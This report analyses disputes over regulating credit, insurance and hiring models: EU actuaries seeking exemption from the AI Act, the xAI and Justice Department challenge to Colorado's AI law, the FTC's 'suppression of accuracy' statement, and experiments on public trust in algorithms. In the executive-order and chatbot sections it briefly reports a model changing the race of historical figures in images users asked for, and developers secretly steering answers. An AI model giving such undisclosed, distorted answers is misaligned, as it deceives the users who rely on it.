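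The German Banking Industry Committee drew a more useful distinction by asking for an exemption only for stand-alone logistic regression models. It accepted that logistic regression can be part of an AI system if other software generates the inputs or regularly retrains the model. The European Central Bank made a similar reservation. But this distinction would be hard to enforce. A lender could use machine-learning software to search millions of bank transactions for patterns that predict default, keep the ten best as fixed inputs, and present the resulting regression as stand-alone. Its ten weights would be readable, but perhaps nobody would know why a pattern such as shopping late at night was one of the inputs.

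### Double regulation and opaque models

Banks and insurers already have to validate their models, document them and answer to supervisors. The Actuarial Association of Europe argued that high-risk duties would add costs "without materially reducing consumer risks" and would distract supervisors from newer and less familiar systems. The concern about cost is reasonable, especially for small insurers, but if a regression is as well documented as the campaigners say, many of the Act's requirements should be cheap to meet. The Act already treats banks as complying with some of its duties if they meet similar ones under financial law.

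More importantly, the European Central Bank explained in the same opinion that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review compliance with the AI Act, because they have a different mandate. They mainly check whether a bank can survive its losses. A credit score that predicts those losses well could fully satisfy them, even if it leads the bank to refuse many immigrants who would have repaid.

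The European Central Bank gave a better example of conflicting rules. The Act exempts the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. But under banking law, banks are expected to use these models in approving loans too, which ties them closely to credit scores, which the Act classes as high-risk. Two authorities could examine almost the same model at different times and give a bank incompatible instructions. The ECB asked for a legal right to share information with the authorities that enforce the Act, but admitted that this would not fully solve the problem.

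The German actuaries also warned of a perverse incentive. If a simple formula carries the same duties as a neural network, a company has less reason to choose the formula. It might use the neural network to gain some accuracy, and customers would then face prices that nobody can explain.

Some evidence supports this concern. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A neural network was more accurate than logistic regression. Given a random defaulter and a random borrower who repaid, it ranked the defaulter as riskier 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for logistic regression. But its approvals were also more unequal. A marginalised group's approval rate was 58% of other applicants' rate under the neural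 network, compared with 67% under logistic regression.

But the regression had a ratio of only 0.67 even though it used no sensitive traits. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a warning sign. Among applicants who would have repaid, the regression's approval rate was also 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A lender will not make this correction unless it first measures the gap, and reading the weights does not measure it.

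One lender's data can't settle the matter, but the results suggest a compromise that none of the main campaigners proposed. Legislators could keep regression in the high-risk category and require the same bias tests, while reducing the explainability paperwork for models that are easy to explain. Companies would then still have a reason to prefer a simple formula.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

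The campaign did not change the Act's scope. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It changed the definition of a "safety component" but not that of an AI system, and it made no exception for GLMs in the high-risk list. It also omitted EIOPA's other proposal, to give financial supervisors a formal part in writing guidelines.

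EIOPA then turned to the Commission, which can revise its guidelines without new legislation. On 10 July EIOPA published another letter, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

The Commission was also preparing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Its draft of May 2026 referred readers to the earlier guidelines for the meaning of "AI system", and so left the dispute over paragraph 42 open (European Commission, 2026). The European actuaries complained in July that the draft could still cover standard actuarial techniques. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises their request to exempt GLMs, GAMs and even mortality tables. The draft would widen the rules in one respect, by including personal pensions in the insurance category. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objected that guidelines cannot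 add products that the Act does not mention.

The Omnibus did give the industry more time, postponing the high-risk duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay applies to neural networks as well as regressions, so it was not based on the argument that regression is familiar.

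The high-risk duties also apply to a credit score put into use before December 2027 only if its design is significantly changed later. A lender that launches a score in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting duties that would apply immediately to a competitor launching the same score a month later. It is unclear whether refitting the weights to new data with the same inputs would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, many regressions could stay outside the high-risk rules for a long time even if the courts decide that they are AI.

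Lenders planning new models can't wait as long. In November 2026, IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* reported that ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, was urging them to test their scores for bias right away because retraining a model takes months.

The Omnibus also gives lenders a reason to want their regressions to count as AI. To find out whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group, a lender usually needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law makes very hard to use. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and the Omnibus extends this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. A lender that says its regression is not AI may be unable to rely on this permission.

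## The US federal case against Colorado's AI law

European banks and insurers asked regulators to leave their formulas alone, saying they were ordinary. In the United States, the Trump administration has attacked Colorado's AI law by arguing that companies make AI less truthful when they adjust it to prevent discrimination. Insurers and score makers used to make this accuracy argument about their own products. The federal government now makes it about private companies' products, and has therefore proposed to police those companies' claims more closely.

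### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful differential treatment or impact because of a trait such as race, sex or disability. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Insurers already subject to an earlier Colorado law, SB 21-169, counted as complying.

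Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. A company breaches it by failing to take sensible precautions, and an unequal result doesn't by itself prove a breach. Under Colorado's law, the main precautions were a written policy for managing risks and an assessment of each system before use. The hypothetical employer that interviewed 80% of men and 50% of women would probably have discovered the difference when it assessed its system. It would then have had to justify screening applicants by gaps in their CVs, or stop doing so.

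Polis expressed "reservations" about the bill's effect on innovation when he signed it. News From The States reports that other leading Colorado Democrats shared them, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the law. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

### Two executive orders

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Its main example was a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures users requested. Vendors could still build in an ideological judgement if users could readily see it. The order covered purchasing, where the government can set terms as a customer, and said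 that Washington should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes Executive Order 14365, from that December, as an attempt to get a similar result without Congress. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

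That phrase assumes the outputs are truthful before anyone alters them. Trump had already told agencies in April 2025 to abandon disparate-impact liability, and the December order added the argument that correcting unequal outcomes produces falsehoods.

### xAI's free-speech claim

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to block SB 24-205. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. Some are that the law burdens interstate commerce or is vague, but the free speech argument is the most relevant to the accuracy claim.

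According to PPC Land, xAI argued that adjusting a model to neutralise perceived bias, for example by further training, changes the model's output, and that Colorado was therefore dictating xAI's speech. xAI also objected to the law's disclosure requirements and to an exemption for AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It argued that the exemption showed the state approved of some unequal treatment and punished the rest.

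xAI also relied on accuracy. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the company's claim in its complaint that Grok answers to "evidence and reason", without regard to "anything that might distort objective truth". Google once told the public that its rankings were objective and told judges that they were opinions. xAI makes roughly both claims in one document. The two are compatible, because an encyclopaedia can aim at the truth and still have free-speech rights. But if training Grok involves expressive choices, xAI can't also say that Grok's answers follow from the evidence without anybody's judgement.

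Free speech is a reasonable argument for protecting a chatbot's answers on politics or history, although courts have not settled whether such answers are speech. The argument is much weaker for a score that a lender uses to refuse a loan. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race can't defend the rejection letter as free expression, and it is hard to see why a computer-generated ranking should have more protection.

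xAI's objection to the disclosures may have been its best. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies, including Musk's X, report on how they handle hate speech and other disputed categories. A court could find that a public statement on managing "algorithmic discrimination" raises the same problem. Even so, that would be a reason to strike down the reporting duty and leave the duty of care in place.

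### The equal-protection claim

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. In practice, a state needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently by race, or to make a company do so.

The department reasons from the fact that almost any model produces different results for different groups. A deployer that must watch for these differences, and may be liable for them, will be tempted to adjust the system until they disappear. The government argues in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department also alleged that the law distorts model outputs. In the Justice Department's press release (2026), one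 official said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

Mortgage bankers raised much the same worry about New Jersey's rule. The worry is reasonable, since a cautious company may find it cheaper to equalise its results across groups than to defend a gap in court. However, SB 24-205 covered unlawful differences and required reasonable care, so a company with a good justification for a gap did not have to remove it. A company could also sometimes reduce a gap without considering anyone's race, by changing what its model predicts.

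The diversity exemption was easier to attack, but the Justice Department exaggerated when it called it a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms". The wording that xAI quoted applies to AI that expands a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as software an employer might use to find more women to invite to apply. Giving women a lower cut-off once they had applied would not expand the applicant pool, and federal employment law would forbid it whatever Colorado exempted. Still, "participant pool" is vague, and the state could have prevented much of the argument by writing the exemption more carefully.

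No judge has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused the case with the agreement of both sides, because Colorado was about to rewrite the law.

### The replacement law

In May 2026 Colorado repealed SB 24-205 before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) compares the two laws.

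| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to generate outputs | Technology that computes an output from personal data to help judge an individual |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Before use | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice | Notice |
| After a refusal | Explanation, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible | Description of the technology's role, a chance to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

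The new law covers more technology than the old one. SB 24-205 used nearly the same definition of AI as the EU, including the word "infers", which European actuaries have argued about. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops that word. A logistic regression clearly counts under the new law, and so would most lenders' points tables. The law exempts calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A company therefore gains little in Colorado by claiming that its system is only a familiar statistical method, although the duties it would avoid are also much lighter than under the old law.

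A business must tell people that it uses such a system. If the system materially influences a refusal, the business has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone who has the authority to change the decision and may not simply "default to the system output". But the business has to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and nobody can demand the correction of a score or prediction. Loomis had a similar problem with COMPAS, since he could check his answers but not how much weight each one received.

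The hypothetical employer could comply without ever discovering that it interviewed a much smaller share of women than of men. A woman it rejected would learn that software had scored her CV, and a manager might look at her application again, but she wouldn't learn about the gap. She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she would first need a reason to suspect discrimination. Connecticut's new law gives employers some incentive to test for bias, because courts there can count earlier testing in their favour.

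### The FTC's deception theory

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A company can deceive by what it implies or leaves out as well as by what it says. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

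The FTC argues that companies sell AI as a way to use human knowledge to solve customers' problems, so customers reasonably expect the system to pursue the goals they give it. The FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. If a company secretly steers the system towards some other goal, its customers get a worse product than they think they paid for. The FTC's example, quoted by Arnold & Porter (2026), is a developer who distorts answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices".

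The FTC accepts that a good answer balances accuracy against brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction. It objects to deliberate, undisclosed steering, and that objection has some merit. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it a materially different aim. But he thought the FTC had read a sweeping promise into advertising that the agency's own rules would mostly treat as puffery, or vague praise that nobody takes literally.

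The next step is harder to defend. The FTC says that a state law that makes companies deceive their customers conflicts with Section 5, and that federal law then prevails. Its example is Colorado, where it says the new law raises "many of the same concerns" as the old one because liability for discrimination puts "pressure" on developers to alter outputs.

Courts find this kind of conflict when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised an FTC chair, argues that neither applies. A company can obey both laws by telling customers that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's law. The FTC concedes in the statement's opening, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that truthful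 disclosure may avert deception, but adds that the disclosure must be clear enough to change what customers expect. Companies may find such a disclosure awkward for marketing, but they can make it. Courts have also narrowed the obstacle doctrine, which the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

Moriarty seems right about this. The FTC is also cautious, saying only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent it conflicts". A policy statement cannot repeal a state law, and a judge would have to find that the state law conflicts with federal law.

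### A wider role for the FTC

The proposal could leave AI companies with more regulation than before. Moriarty points out that if selling an AI system implies a promise of ideology-free answers, it may imply other promises too. Users might reasonably expect a shopping assistant to recommend the best product rather than a paying partner's, or a chatbot to use their personal details only for the purpose they intended. A future FTC could sue companies for breaking any of these implied promises. Moriarty also doubts that the theory fits the FTC's precedents, because in the 1980s the commission declined to treat a pure failure to mention something as deception, fearing that the concept would have no limits.

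The free-market R Street Institute agreed with the FTC that differing state laws burden companies. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer counted more than 1,800 pending AI bills and wanted Congress to set a national framework. But they opposed "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials and warned that the proposal could open "a real Pandora's Box". Their position is more consistent than the administration's because they object to both state and federal officials judging a model's output.

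The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had backed Bernstein against the export rules, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". EFF filed its objections jointly with two other advocacy groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026).

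"Accuracy" is also ambiguous for a language model. In its initial training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it is accurate in that sense if it predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. Developers then train it further to be helpful and truthful, so there is no unaltered output for a state to distort. Further training can make answers more or less true, and finding out which requires comparing the answers with the facts.

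### A score that was accurate about the wrong thing

The federal argument assumes that reducing bias makes an AI system's results less accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, provides a well-known counterexample from American health care. It examined a commercial risk score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score did not use race. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

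The model predicted patients' costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were more ill. Among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The model therefore scored them as if they were healthier. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to get a place, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

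The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They looked at the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all chronic conditions in this group | Share of this group who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
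| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the model predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the change suppressed accuracy depends on which patients the model is meant to find. The score's manufacturer found the same bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

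Counting chronic conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either, since a patient who can't see a doctor may never get a diagnosis. A hospital whose real aim is to save money has a reason to predict cost. But the data can't determine whether it should aim to save money or to meet need, so the hospital has to choose. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the FTC is wrong to claim that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate. The hospital study supports this objection, at least to the extent of showing that not every correction reduces accuracy.

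The FTC's own theory might apply to such a score. If a vendor promised to find the patients with the greatest health needs but sold a model that predicted spending, hospitals would not be getting the product they expected. The vendor could avoid deceiving them by predicting health needs instead, which would also reduce the racial gap.

### When equal outcomes reduce accuracy

In other cases the trade-off is real. Suppose a clinic has 150 places for patients at risk of a medical crisis, and two groups of 1,000 patients each. Group A has 100 patients with a 50% risk, and group B has 50. Everyone else has a 10% risk. If the clinic picks the patients at highest risk, it takes 100 from A and 50 from B, and reaches about 75 people who would have had a crisis. If it has to take 75 from each group, it turns away 25 high-risk patients in A to make room for 25 low-risk patients in B, and reaches about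 65.

Under the equal split, ten people go without help they needed. The target and the data are sound here, so the clinic can't avoid this by improving the model. The conflict between fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute is similar. A legislature might still prefer the equal split, for example because group A has had most of the places for years, but it ought to admit that some people will go without help they need as a result. Patients and doctors might well want to know that too.

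This is the best version of the accuracy claim, and it is narrower than the administration's. In the example, every patient's risk score stays the same under both rules, and the clinic only changes what it does with the scores. Similarly, suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default. Recording the risk as 9% would produce "false results," but keeping the 12% figure and deciding to lend to people with up to that level of risk would not.

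The administration could reply that a developer sells scores and doesn't make the lending decision, so a developer that fears liability will change the scores. This makes the accuracy claim more plausible for developers than for deployers. But a developer can also choose a better target for its scores to predict, as the health score's manufacturer did, or warn its customers about a gap and let them decide what to do. SB 24-205 would have required a warning about known risks of discrimination. The replacement law requires only a more general account of the product's limitations.

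### Chatbots and decision tools

The administration's most persuasive examples come from chatbots. Someone who asks for a picture of America's founders wants to know what they looked like, and a company that secretly sets its model to vary the founders' race gives a false answer. Disclosing such settings is a sensible remedy.

Colorado's laws mainly concern tools such as those that rank job applicants. The customer for such a tool is the employer, not the applicant, and the employer presumably expects a tool sold for use in Colorado to comply with the state's discrimination law. If the vendor tests the tool for bias and says so in the contract, it is hard to say whom the vendor has deceived.

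SB 26-189 already largely makes this distinction. It exempts software that answers questions in ordinary language, provided the software isn't intended or marketed for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. It also excludes search and content moderation. Grok could therefore discuss historical injustices however xAI liked, but it would come under the law if xAI sold it to banks for choosing borrowers. The boundary isn't perfect, because a manager can paste 50 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The employer would then be using the chatbot to make a hiring decision, and the law could treat the employer as the deployer.

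### The position in December 2026

The lawsuit is still on hold, and by mid-November the only new docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI has to ask for an injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for those rules, so xAI's motion should be due by the end of January. xAI will have less to challenge because the new law drops the duty of care and the diversity exemption. If Grok falls under the chatbot exclusion, xAI may also struggle to show that the new law harms it.

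The state held its hearing on the draft rules on 26 October, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on time. But the April order bars Weiser from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The order also covers the replacement law, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI, so a lender that ignored the law in its first weeks might never face a penalty.

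Weiser's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. On 31 July the FTC stopped taking comments on its statement, and it does not appear to have issued a final version.

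## Experiments on what people accept

xAI, the FTC and the European actuaries each wanted a court or regulator to accept a particular description of AI, as truthful, accurate or familiar. Psychologists have tested whether such descriptions also change what the public accepts. Usually they show volunteers a vignette, a short invented story about a decision, and vary one detail, such as the name of the system that made it. In the most recent experiments, wording alone has had little effect, but true statistics that were beside the point made a discriminatory model look fairer.

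### Mechanical wording and irrelevant statistics

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. About half read a version with humanlike language, and the rest read the same content in mechanical terms. For example, "smart engines" became "complex sets of algorithms". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

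When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people, who read articles warning of catastrophe, came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change opinions if the content is strong enough. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, also found no overall difference in trust among 954 people who read humanlike or mechanical descriptions of fictitious products.

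However, calling AI "just statistics" involves more than removing humanlike language. The mechanical texts did not say that the systems were objective, and some said that companies used them to influence people, a detail that someone claiming AI is value-free would leave out.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) came closer to testing the accuracy claim in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

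Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates while able to see the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's details, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's record and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

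People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. The group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or sex, and fewer did so in the other groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups, and nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

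The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. But the experiment resembles real marketing. The foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment advertised how much data it had, though a defendant can't judge from that whether the score is fair.

### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest test of labels. The researchers first showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms without describing any system. On a five-point scale, people rated the competence of "artificial intelligence" at 4.01 and that of a "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.44. They also thought of AI as more humanlike.

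"Statistical model" was the least familiar of the ten terms, with a rating of 2.29, compared with 2.98 for "artificial intelligence" and 4.34 for "computer". Actuaries may find regression ordinary, but the claim that AI is a familiar method could puzzle the public. When participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, its name made no significant difference. They thought it would do better than a person at predicting the weather and worse at diagnosing mental illness.

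In a second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated his performance from the content and tone of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned him to check a part of a machine in a factory. The researchers gave the system one of six names or replaced it with a human manager. They then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted it to be a good one.

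| Who or what decided | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
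| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the task was evaluating Chris, changing "artificial intelligence" to "sophisticated statistical model" raised the average fairness rating by 1.05 points and the average trust rating by 1.19. These effects are sizeable, at about 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied). The average fairness rating moved from the scale's "slightly unfair" to "neither fair nor unfair". The statistical model was still rated 1.75 points below the manager.

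The same name scored lowest on both measures when the task was assigning maintenance work. The task affected ratings much more than the name did. Participants rated AI's fairness 2.62 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it.

Langer and colleagues also asked seven questions about procedure, including whether it was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The system's name made no significant difference to the combined score. In the evaluation task, the score averaged 2.22 out of 5 when the system was called AI and 2.27 when it was called a statistical model. The researchers suggest that effects on individual questions may have cancelled out. People may also have cared whether Chris had any say, which renaming the system does not change.

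The word "sophisticated" may explain part of the result, since none of the other names included a word of praise. Each version of the story had only 40 to 48 readers, and they knew almost nothing about the system except its name. The researchers expect labels to matter less when people learn how a system was tested and how often it is right.

The results may also be out of date. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that acceptance of AI had fallen and suggested that people's idea of what counts as AI may have changed. A repeat of the labelling experiment could find a larger or smaller gap between "AI" and "statistical model".

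### Taking advice, and rejecting it after a mistake

Other researchers have measured what people do with a formula's answer. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

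Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 70 kg, is advised that he weighs 80 kg, and changes her answer to 74 kg. She moved 4 of the 10 kg between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even without knowing how the algorithm worked. The tasks included making a visual estimate and judging the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

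Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) seem to have found the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion*. Some of their participants watched an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to tie their pay to its future forecasts or to a human's. They were less likely to choose the algorithm than participants who hadn't watched it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Studies since Meehl have shown that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, so this reaction can lead people to choose the less accurate forecaster.

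The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's had watched one make errors. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the algorithm even in a task where they were told it was a sophisticated statistical model from a university admissions office.

People may also accept AI more readily when they see a summary of its past success than when they see its individual mistakes. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments on medical care. Patients preferred a human when the human and the AI had equally good records, but preferred the AI when they knew its record was better.

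In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Federal parole examiners may likewise have accepted the Salient Factor Score more easily because they could override it, though prisoners could not.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

People may also blame a company less when a machine discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. More than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway took part, according to Gaskell's *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, apparently because they thought a machine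 could not have a prejudiced motive. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced inequality.

These participants assumed part of the value-free claim, though no one had told them that the algorithm was neutral. They became more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built it. So it may help critics to show who made the choices behind a model.

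Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. A plaintiff in an American disparate-impact case does not have to prove a prejudiced motive, so a juror who excused the company because an algorithm has no such motive would be applying the wrong test. That reasoning would be easier to defend in a disparate-treatment case, where intent usually matters, unless someone had deliberately built in the bias.

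The explanation about motives is not settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reported four studies with 1,252 people, who judged an algorithm to be more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects. The poster contradicts the proposed reason for the weaker outrage, but there could be another reason for it.

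CU Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) offers some further support from an experiment in which either a sales manager or an algorithm set an insurer's prices. People thought that charging demographic groups different prices was fairer when the algorithm did it, and they were more willing to buy. The researchers attribute this to customers feeling less judged by an algorithm than by a person. The difference disappeared for prices based on time and demand, and for discounts to disadvantaged customers. An insurer could therefore benefit from saying that an algorithm set the kind of prices that Chappelle and the women in *Manhart* objected to.

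### Does the description change support for regulation?

*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises advocates on communication, covers three surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Many of them read a plain description of AI as a computer process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", which an actuary could also use to request an exemption from regulation.

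According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the definition made people less likely to think of AI as conscious, but was not enough by itself to show them that AI can be biased. Adding that AI has no awareness reduced fears of an AI takeover, but the institute warned that it might also strengthen the belief that AI is objective. Explaining that biased data produce biased results slightly reduced agreement that AI is unbiased, by about 3% compared with a group that read nothing. A text about AI amplifying society's biases also had a small effect, reducing agreement by about 4%.

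The FrameWorks Institute nevertheless recommends starting with the definition. Its toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), says that this "creates space to talk about bias, power, and accountability". Like the "stochastic parrots" paper, the toolkit uses a modest description of AI to invite scrutiny. The surveys also asked about policies such as independent audits of training data, but the published results cover only beliefs about AI, so they do not show whether calling AI pattern-finding makes people want more regulation or less.

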